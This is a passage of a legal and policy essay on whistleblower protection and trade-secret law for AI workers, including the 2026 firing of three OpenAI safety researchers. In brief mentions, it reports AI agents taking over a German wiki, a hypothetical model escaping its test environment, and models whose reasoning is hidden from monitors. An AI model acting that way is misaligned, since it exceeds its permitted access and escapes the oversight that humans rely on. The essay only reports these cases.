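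Title VII is an important exception because it protects workers who "oppose" discrimination without specifying whom they may tell. In *Johnson v. University of Cincinnati* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that complaining to a newspaper could count as opposition. The worker has to behave reasonably, so giving a reporter the model itself would be riskier for the engineer than saying that it passes fewer women. Title VII would not protect a tester who told the same reporter about a model escaping its test environment.

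The National Labor Relations Act may also protect some conversations with the press. It covers most non-managerial employees who act together over their working conditions. Data labellers could rely on it if they jointly told a journalist about low pay or the violent images they have to review. The Act usually does not cover a warning that a model endangers the public.

Federal civil servants have broader rights to speak to the press. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut marshals from some overnight missions to save money. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, so he could claim protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act. No comparable federal law would protect an engineer at an AI company who gave a journalist an equally serious warning.

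The table compares the laws that matter most to AI workers. It assumes that the report meets each law's other conditions.

| Law | Inside the company | Government agencies | Congress | Outside experts or press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act (securities) | Only if the worker has also told the SEC | The SEC | Only if the worker has also told the SEC | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | A supervisor, or someone who can investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement | Any member or committee | No |
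| Title VII | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the worker acts reasonably | Sometimes, if the worker acts reasonably |
| California, section 1102.5 | Someone with authority over the worker, or who can investigate or correct the violation | Any government or law enforcement agency | A committee holding an inquiry; otherwise unclear | No |
| New York, section 740 | A supervisor | Any public body, usually after the worker has tried to tell the employer | Members and staff, on the same condition | No |
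| California SB 53 | Someone with authority over the worker, or a colleague on the safety staff who can investigate or correct the problem | The state Attorney General or a federal authority | Not named; "federal authority" may include it | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | A supervisor, or someone who can investigate or act | Regulators, law enforcement and the US Attorney General | Any member or committee | No |

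The federal bill would leave the last column almost unchanged.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That column was at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Much of the argument is about what they told people outside the company.

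Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the fullest account of the investigation, which comes from the Wall Street Journal. In September a news article said that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the messaging app Signal.

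OpenAI reportedly suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. This is weak evidence of a leak, since people who worry about hackers routinely use the feature, but some of what the researchers wrote may now be unrecoverable. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

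OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Huo that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not published the details.

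In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the article about Astra and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs. They also give separate accounts of what OpenAI had told each of them.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach with Redwood Research. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
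- Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked its IT staff to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

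These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident, although Korbak says METR was the only reason it gave him. Wang's explanation does not involve telling an outsider anything, so sharing information with a safety group may not explain all three dismissals.

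### Whether any law protected them

When the news broke, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. But he said disclosure to outside safety organisations was "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and probably shouldn't be. Nolan agrees that the three would probably not qualify for whistleblower protection.

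He seems to be right about the law. Title VII can protect reports to outsiders, but nobody has suggested that the researchers were complaining about discrimination at work.

Even by their own account, the researchers' conversations with outsiders don't give them much of a whistleblower claim. They describe authorised collaboration with outside experts, which they saw as part of their jobs. If that is accurate, OpenAI may have treated them very unfairly, but the conversations were ordinary work and did not report a violation to anyone who could act on it. If OpenAI's suspicions are accurate, the researchers disclosed information to the wrong recipient.

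The three safety staff OpenAI fired would have a better legal claim if they had also raised concerns inside the company. As safety staff, they were probably among the few workers SB 53 covers. If one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, and that report had contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. Balesni says the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. But their letter does not mention reporting a particular violation, and general advocacy for safer models is not enough.

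OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he said the company had also told him that an internal memo about security was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. If he was right, his best legal argument would have concerned the memo, since colleagues and directors can be protected recipients. He would still have needed to show that the memo reported a violation.

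On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI the letter that Constantin describes about the three people dismissed that month. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions but, unlike a committee subpoena, could not force OpenAI to reply.

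Several facts that would decide the case are unknown. OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or design details it believes the researchers disclosed, or which rules it believes they broke. It is unclear whether the company answered the Democrats' questions. As of early December 2026, the three researchers do not appear to have sued, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on their dismissals.

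### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon instead left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about the dangers of AI. Huo reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his resignation and that his warnings were about where the technology was heading. Huo's account does not suggest that Coxon revealed a confidential document, test result or dataset, though it does not rule it out.

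A person who resigns and gives only opinions has much less need for a whistleblower law. The company can no longer fire him, and it cannot sue him for misusing a trade secret if he has not used one. An agreement he signed could still restrict what he says.

Nobody can check a warning that comes without evidence. The public may trust a former Anthropic researcher because he has seen things outsiders haven't, but he cannot show them what he saw without taking the risk he has avoided. His warning still reached lawmakers. If the tester also gave a warning without evidence, she could say that her company runs dangerous tests carelessly, but she could not give the date, the model or the missing safeguard that an investigator would need.

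### The case for protecting reports to outsiders

The best argument for allowing disclosures to more recipients is that the current ones may not act on a disclosure or may not understand it. A state attorney general's office has many lawyers but may have nobody who can tell from an evaluation log whether a model hid its reasoning. The outside groups have people who can. OpenAI itself turned to METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach, and their report helped show the scale of the attack, even though they had only six days inside the company.

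Outsiders have also exposed incidents that a company kept quiet. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it (Nolan). Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the October dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to oversee themselves. When a company both chooses the outside evaluators and decides which conversations with them are misconduct, its employees will be careful about volunteering bad news.

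The main argument against protecting such reports is that a secret is very hard to recover once it is out. The details that interest a safety researcher, such as how a new design affects a model's reasoning, may also interest competitors and foreign governments. Weeks before the dismissals became public, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

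It would also be hard to define an outside expert. AI safety is a small field in which people change jobs often. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. These moves don't suggest bad faith, but information given to an independent researcher could easily end up at a rival a year later. If the law protected disclosure to any "safety organisation", a competitor could fund one to get access to other companies' information.

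Bullock's doubts are therefore persuasive when the expert is free to pass the information on, but less so if the law names a few qualified organisations and holds them to the same duties of secrecy as officials. Under such a rule, someone in Korbak's position could have known in advance what he was allowed to discuss. The three researchers similarly urge OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

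The government could also bring in the experts. The tester would report to the Attorney General, whose office would hire METR or a university laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Her report would then reach people with the technical skill to understand it, and she wouldn't have to choose them. This works only if the office can pay the experts and hire them quickly.

Insiders can sometimes consult outside experts without revealing secrets. For example, an engineer can ask a statistician whether her test's pass rates suggest bias without naming her employer or product. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, set up a service called Third Opinion to put such questions to independent experts. This approach is less useful when the worrying detail is itself secret, such as a new model design.

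### Public disclosure as a last resort

Protecting disclosures to the public is harder to justify, because a journalist's readers include everyone from whom the company has good reason to keep the information. But if public disclosure is never protected, a worker whose warnings lead to no action must either stay silent or lose her protection by going public.

The 2024 "right to warn" letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, proposed a compromise in which workers would first use an anonymous process to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would stay free to tell the public if no adequate process existed. European Union law goes further and can protect a public disclosure when earlier reports have failed or the danger is imminent.

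Under a US law along these lines, the tester might be able to go to the press at once if her managers planned to connect an unsafe model to the internet that evening and she could not reach any official. The engineer would first need to give an agency a fair chance to respond, because a court is unlikely to call the harm from her firm's model an imminent danger, even though women are losing interviews because of it every day.

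It is difficult to decide when a channel has failed. Agencies often cannot tell a whistleblower what they are doing, so three months of silence may mean they have ignored her or are preparing a subpoena. A fixed deadline would be clearer than asking her to guess. The law would also need to limit what she could publish. She could tell a newspaper that a model had given expert help with a biological weapon without printing the prompts or the answers.

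With those limits, protection as a last resort seems better than none. It would give companies and agencies a strong reason to answer reports in time, and a worker who published more than she needed to would still lose her protection. But a frightened employee may misjudge what is safe to reveal, and a correction cannot undo the release of a dangerous detail. These risks are a good reason to make the confidential channels work first.

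### Where AI workers can report now

No single US office handles reports about AI. A worker has to match her concern to an agency, and the agency that handles retaliation is often not the one that handles the underlying problem.

| Office | What it can do with a report from an AI worker |
|---|---|
| SEC | Investigate lies to investors, and pay for information that leads to large sanctions |
| EEOC | Investigate discrimination in employment, though it now avoids cases based only on disparate impact |
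| FTC | Investigate false claims to customers |
| OSHA | Handle retaliation complaints under the federal laws it enforces, but not investigate the AI system itself |
| State attorneys general | Enforce state laws, including SB 53 in California |
| Members and committees of Congress | Ask questions and hold hearings; committees can issue subpoenas |

State attorneys general may be the most useful of these for frontier AI. In September 2026, New York's attorney general called on AI workers to come forward. The invitation does not change who is protected, but the office is a public body under section 740, so a report to it can qualify for protection. A New York worker should check whether she has to tell her employer before she reports to the office.

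In the same period, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the FTC opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. A worker's information is more useful during an open investigation because officials can use it in an existing case.

Subpoena power also reduces how much the engineer has to take. She could tell an investigator that the bias test exists, when the firm ran it and which team keeps the results. The investigator could then demand the file from the firm, and the engineer would not have to copy anything. An office that can only receive documents gives workers a reason to remove them, which puts both secrets and the workers at risk.

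A competent office would need technical staff to decide which documents to demand, and a secure way to receive reports from people who may be using a company laptop. It should also tell workers at the start what not to send. For instance, someone reporting a dangerous biological capability should not email the instructions the model produced.

Speed matters more for warnings about AI than in most whistleblower programmes. An investigator who takes six months over an accounting fraud may still recover the money. But if a tester calls a government office on Monday about a test planned for Thursday, the office needs someone who can understand the warning that day and a lawyer who can seek a court order before Thursday. It also needs a legal basis for the order, which it may lack if the test breaks no law or published promise.

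## When models and training data are trade secrets

An employer that cannot lawfully fire a worker for making a report may still sue her over it. At an AI company, the most likely claim is that she disclosed a trade secret. Companies use that term for almost anything they want to keep confidential, but the legal definition is narrower and may not cover some of the documents a whistleblower needs most.

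### The legal test, item by item

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

1. People who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
2. It has economic value because they don't know it.
3. Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

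Until 2016, the federal definition of a trade secret referred to what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information, so the test now depends mainly on what rivals know. A data-cleaning method that every AI developer uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

A worker can disclose a trade secret by repeating the contents of documents from memory. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets if they meet the same conditions as other information.

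| Information | Strength of the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong, unless the company has released them | A copy lets a rival run the model without paying to train it |
| Source code | Strong for original parts | Much code relies on published methods and free software |
| Labels and labelling instructions | Usually strong | They cost money to produce, though the company must also bind its suppliers to secrecy |
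| Filtering rules | Depends on how original they are | Every developer removes duplicates, but a new way to pick useful pages could be valuable |
| List of data sources | Strong for an exact list with proportions, weak for broad categories | Rivals already know that developers use public web pages |
| The dataset itself | Weak for a single scraped page, stronger for a cleaned collection | Anyone can read the page, but choosing and cleaning millions of them takes work |
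| Incident reports | Mixed | Technical details may help a rival, but the fact that something went wrong rarely does |
| Internal bias results | Doubtful | Their secrecy is valuable mostly because customers don't know them |

Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the clearest case of a trade secret. A leading developer spends heavily to produce them, and a thief who copies the file gets the finished model. Outsiders can train another model to imitate its answers, but that doesn't give them the original weights.

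Scraped data raise a question of ownership, because the owner of a trade secret must have rightful title to it or a licence. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that xAI claims secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. The objection is good if xAI claims the works themselves, but weaker if it claims only the selection, since a company doesn't need to own a novel to keep its use in training secret.

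Bias results are the most important case for whistleblowers where trade secret status is doubtful. The résumé firm would lose customers if its pass rates got out, so their secrecy is clearly worth money. A rival couldn't use the figures 30% and 42% to build a better model, but it could show them to the firm's customers and win their business, and the firm would argue that this is enough to make the figures a trade secret. A court may well disagree, because on that reasoning almost any embarrassing fact about a company could be a trade secret. The firm would have a stronger claim that a full report showing which résumé features caused the gap is a trade secret, since a rival with the same problem could use it to save months of work.

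### Why companies rely on secrecy, and why few people can check

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for about twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. Katyal argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) and *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), left some software with so little patent protection that its developers have little reason to publish. Her example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The argument is too strong for AI as a whole, because companies still obtain many AI patents. But a patent on a way of filtering training data would be hard to enforce when rivals filter their data in private.

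Copyright is a poor substitute for trade secrecy because it protects the wording of code but not the method, so a rival can write different code that does the same thing. It may not protect weights at all, since no person wrote them.

Secrecy is cheaper and can last indefinitely. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret or persuade an examiner that it has one. Katyal describes the resulting circularity, in which nobody can tell whether code qualifies without examining it, and the company can object that examining it would endanger the secret. Most companies therefore simply assert secrecy. In the New Jersey breathalyser case, the code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably didn't qualify, but this came out only because a court had made the developer disclose the code.

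A judge can examine the material privately, but a worker has to decide whether to speak before that happens. Every file she opens may be marked "confidential". The label is some evidence that the company tried to keep the file secret, but it doesn't show that the contents would be worth anything to a rival.

### What a company can do to a worker who discloses

Misappropriation means unlawfully acquiring, using or disclosing another's trade secret. An engineer who opens a file as part of her job has acquired it lawfully, but she misappropriates it if she discloses it without the company's consent and knows, or should know, that she has a duty to keep it secret. An outside expert who passes it on, knowing that the engineer broke that duty, may also be liable.

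A company can sue a worker under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* unless the immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers applies. The court can issue an injunction forbidding her to disclose the secret, and can order her to take steps to protect it. It can't stop her from taking a new job merely because of what she knows.

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also send officers to seize a laptop or drive before the worker hears of the case. The company must show, among other things, that she has the secret, that she probably misappropriated it by improper means, and that she would hide or destroy it if warned. Disappearing messages, like those in some of the OpenAI researchers' chats, could help a company argue the last point.

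The company cannot take part in the seizure or look at what the officers take, and the court must normally hold a hearing within seven days. If the seizure was wrongful, the worker can sue for damages. But until the hearing she may have no access to her own evidence.

The company can also recover its losses and anything the worker gained. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award the company up to twice that amount on top and make her pay its legal fees. A $2 million loss could then cost her $6 million plus fees. If the company sued in bad faith, it may have to pay her fees, but she has to fund her defence in the meantime.

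A company needs more than suspicion to win a trade secret suit. xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there, and a federal judge dismissed the case twice in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A worker who keeps company files on a personal drive would be much easier to sue.

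Misappropriation can also be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Someone who steals a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to 10 years in prison. The maximum is 15 years if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had taken files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China.

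A worker who gives a reporter the results of a failed safety test usually isn't trying to make money for anyone, so prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent that the 10-year offence requires. Intent would be much easier to prove if she took the same results to a new employer.

### California's training data law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data that they might otherwise keep secret. They must post a high-level summary of the data for any system they offer to the public in California, including systems released since 2022. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the 12 required topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and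 whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A day later it posted a brief summary that it said gave away no secrets.

The company's trade secret argument rests on the constitutional rule that government may not take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. xAI makes two versions of the argument:

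- California is taking its secrets outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets.
- The law interferes too much with the secrets' value. Here a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A company with a new, efficient rule for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, which also suggests that a summary need not destroy valuable secrets.

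xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It can also point to a case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. But the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, as Lawfare explains, so the case offers little guidance. A cigarette formula is also much closer to a recipe than a list of broad data sources is.

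In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*), but xAI had not shown that its own were. It had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The circularity usually helps companies, but it hurt xAI here because xAI wanted protection for secrets it had described only in general terms.

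Bernal also thought it too early to accept xAI's claim that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He saw a "distinct possibility" that the company's free speech claim would succeed, but he did not think it likely, because the summaries probably count as commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than other speech.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to post their summaries.

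A ruling for xAI could affect whistleblowers whose reports don't concern training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear it would undermine other transparency laws. If SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework were struck down too, employees would have fewer violations to report.

### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union requires more detail under a similar rule for general-purpose models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires companies that supply these models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The domain requirement is lower for small firms.

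The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act calls for a summary of training data that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so that companies can protect their trade secrets. A company must name the sites it relied on most, but doesn't have to explain exactly how it filtered or combined their pages. Once it has named a website in a public summary in Europe, it can hardly claim in a court elsewhere, such as in the United States, that the name is secret.

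### How a false summary helps a whistleblower

When a company has to publish a statement about its data, an employee can compare the statement with the files. Suppose a data engineer at a chatbot company reads in its California summary that the training data contain no personal information, but she knows they include patients' medical records. She can tell the Attorney General that the summary is false. Section 1102.5 should protect her because she is reporting a suspected breach of AB 2013, and she doesn't have to work out whether collecting the records broke a privacy law.

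AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it. A worker's protection under section 1102.5 doesn't depend on whether the state brings a case.

Employees have less to report when a company's summary of its training data is vague. OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and synthetic data. An employee who found pirated books in a collection described as "public material" might struggle to show that the description was false. She would have a clearer case if the company had also denied using copyrighted work.

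SB 53 leaves a different gap. Hattingh points out that, like New York's RAISE Act and unlike AB 2013, it exempts trade secrets from disclosure. The exemption makes the two laws that have it easier to defend in court but brings back the circularity, because the public can't check whether a redacted paragraph in a safety framework hides a trade secret or the lack of a safeguard. An employee who has read the original can check, and could report a redaction that the law doesn't allow.

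### Whether evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret

The simplest protection for whistleblowers would be a rule that evidence of wrongdoing is never a trade secret. The federal definition contains no such rule, but there is a good argument for one. Trade secret law encourages companies to invest in useful information by stopping rivals from taking it. A company that hides a crime gains from secrecy only by avoiding punishment, and there is no reason to encourage that.

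Katyal's example of Volkswagen shows the rule's appeal and a problem with it. The carmaker programmed its diesel vehicles to perform differently in emissions tests than on the road, and the secrecy of its software helped it deceive regulators for years. Volkswagen had no legitimate interest in hiding the code that detected emissions tests. But the same software presumably also contained lawful engineering work, and if one illegal function removed protection from all of it, rivals could have copied the rest.

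AI files often have the same mixture. A program that discards résumés with career breaks may also contain a clever method for spotting fake qualifications. The worker may also be wrong about the violation. If the engineer published the program and the 0.71 figure turned out to come from a coding error, the firm would have lost a real secret even though no violation had occurred.

The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of court-made law, recognises that a person may sometimes be free to disclose a genuine trade secret if it bears on public health or safety, or on a crime. This lets a judge consider how much a worker revealed and to whom, but the worker can't know beforehand whether a court will excuse her disclosure.

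A better rule would separate the fact of a violation from the technology involved. The company could not claim the violation as a trade secret, and the worker could disclose enough detail for someone to verify it. Code, weights and methods would stay protected, except when the worker disclosed them to someone legally allowed to see them. This rule would cover most reports about bias and false claims, which usually need only a few figures or dates. It would help less when a tester's evidence of danger lies in the model's design.

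### Which of the engineer's documents are trade secrets

The firm's sales brochure is not a trade secret, because the firm gave it to customers. A contract containing the same claim about licensed data might also include confidential prices, which the engineer should leave out.

The two pass rates are probably not trade secrets either, for the same reasons that it is doubtful bias results in general qualify. The firm could reasonably claim trade secrecy for any pages of the full test report that explain how its engineers measured bias or which features they plan to change.

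The scraping logs are harder to classify. The firm has a weak claim that its copying of résumés from a particular website is a trade secret, since the website's operator may be able to see the copying in its own records. It has a stronger claim for the technical details, such as how its software avoided being blocked.

The company would have trouble claiming the scraped résumés themselves as trade secrets. To show that rivals couldn't readily obtain them by proper means, it might have to argue that scraping the site, which is how it got them, is improper. The engineer should still not pass them around, because they contain other people's personal information.

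The model's weights and any original source code are almost certainly trade secrets, but she needs neither to report what she found. It is less clear whether the instructions to mark down career breaks are a trade secret. The firm could claim the full set of instructions as the product of long experience, though a single crude rule that anyone could think of has little value to a rival.

She can therefore describe all three problems on a page she writes herself, including the pass rates, the test date, the name of the scraped site and the sentence from the brochure. A court would probably find no trade secret on it. Her confidentiality agreement may still forbid her to show it to a journalist, because such agreements usually cover much more than trade secrets.

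## US immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence

The engineer can describe her findings on one page that probably contains no trade secret. But her lawyer may want to read the full bias report before advising her, and the tester's evidence may be in the model's design. Both workers can show such material in confidence to an official or a lawyer under the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b).

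### Menell's proposal

Before 2016, a worker who gave her employer's secrets to the government relied on a judge to excuse the disclosure in the public interest. The federal criminal law on trade secrets exempted reports to a government body only if that body had "lawful authority" over the violation, as the notes to the official text on GovInfo show. The exception did not cover a worker who picked the wrong agency or went to a lawyer first.

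In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Berkeley law professor Peter Menell wrote that a growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers over nondisclosure agreements, and that a company could do this even if its secrets never reached the public. He proposed a clearer protection that would let workers disclose secrets to people already legally bound to keep them. Federal officials are accountable for revealing trade secrets without permission, and lawyers must protect their clients' confidences. A secret disclosed to a regulator therefore remains secret, and its owner loses little.

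Menell (2017) recounts in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that an early draft of his longer article reached congressional staff. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley turned the idea into an amendment, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously supported in January 2016. Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, said companies too often punished people "for simply telling the truth".

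Lawyers for trade secret owners had concerns about the immunity. Law360's *New Whistleblower Protections Could Endanger Trade Secrets* (2016) warned that agencies might release the secrets in response to freedom of information requests, despite an exemption for trade secrets. An article on the legal site JD Supra objected that the immunity applies even when the secret's owner is not the one suspected of breaking the law. For example, an AI worker who reports a customer's fraud could disclose her employer's secrets even though her employer had done nothing wrong.

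These drawbacks seem acceptable for disclosures to an agency with good security and a duty of secrecy. Menell's reasoning is weaker for members of Congress, who are free to publish what they hear. The statute refers only to a "government official", so a worker who gives a member technical secrets should at least ask for confidentiality in writing.

### What each clause requires

The main clause covers confidential disclosure to a lawyer, or "directly or indirectly" to an official at any level of government. Because any official qualifies, a worker no longer loses protection by writing to the wrong agency. "Indirectly" covers a lawyer who passes the file on. The clause protects any "individual", so it covers more people than most bans on retaliation do, including outside evaluators and data labellers at suppliers. It probably doesn't protect a worker who sends the file to a regulator in Brussels,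 because the clause appears to cover only American officials.

The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The law can be civil or criminal, federal or local. A suspicion is enough, so the engineer can give her lawyer the full bias report to find out whether the gap in pass rates is illegal.

A separate clause lets someone include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document if they file it under seal, meaning that the court keeps it from the public. This clause does not contain the word "solely". A worker who files first and asks for a seal afterwards may already have made the secret public.

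If a worker sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law, she may give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case. She has to file any document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order. Suppose the résumé firm fires the engineer and claims that the bias test never existed. She can file the test report under seal to prove that it did, but she can't give the report to reporters.

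Employers must give notice of the immunity in any agreement with a worker, contractor or consultant about trade secrets or confidential information. The agreement can instead refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. This duty applies to agreements made or updated since 11 May 2016, the day the act took effect.

The penalty for omitting the notice is modest. Under the DTSA, an employer that sues a worker who never received the notice cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct. If the employer lost $2 million, the worker's possible liability would fall from $6 million plus fees to $2 million. The omission does not cancel the agreement, and the penalty provision contains no reference to claims under state trade secret law, which may also allow extra damages.

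Under the last clause, the immunity does not excuse conduct that another law forbids, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", unless the immunity expressly covers it. A worker who guesses a colleague's password to get the bias report may be immune for showing it to a lawyer and still be liable for breaking into the account.

### Unum v. Loftus and the cost of an early defeat

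Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurance company Unum. In September 2016 a company lawyer interviewed him in an internal investigation of how Unum handled claims. Later that week he carried several boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but kept the documents. His lawyer told Unum that the documents might be evidence of misconduct and that Loftus had secured them to prevent their destruction. Unum sued Loftus for misappropriating trade secrets.

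In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim against Loftus, who had argued that he gave the documents to his lawyer to investigate a violation. According to Trading Secrets (2016), a blog on trade secret law, the judge treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to establish. At such an early stage, a court normally works from the facts in the employer's complaint, and Unum's did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether all of them had gone to his lawyer, or what else he planned to do with them.

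The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to give the documents to the court and destroy their copies. Loftus could not give them to anyone else without the court's permission.

Menell criticized the Loftus decision in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress chose an immunity because the expense of defending a lawsuit is enough to keep people quiet even if they would eventually win. He wanted courts to dismiss a trade secret claim once a worker swears that she disclosed the documents only to a lawyer or official, for a permitted purpose, unless the employer has concrete evidence otherwise. The judge had also counted Loftus's failure to file a whistleblower suit against him. Menell replied that nearly every whistleblower case begins before any suit is filed, and that suits under the False Claims Act start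 under seal, so the company wouldn't know about one.

He is right about the purpose, but the text supports him less than he suggests. It provides that a person "shall not be held" liable, which still allows a court to decide the question after both sides have produced evidence, and it contains no procedure for sworn statements. His objection to the order is stronger, because a court that is unsure whether someone is a whistleblower can forbid him to give documents to competitors without also requiring its permission before he gives them to the government.

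Loftus might have done better to file an answer to the complaint, giving his own account, and then ask for judgment, as Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests. Because he moved to dismiss straight away, the judge could consider only Unum's version of the facts.

### When the immunity worked early

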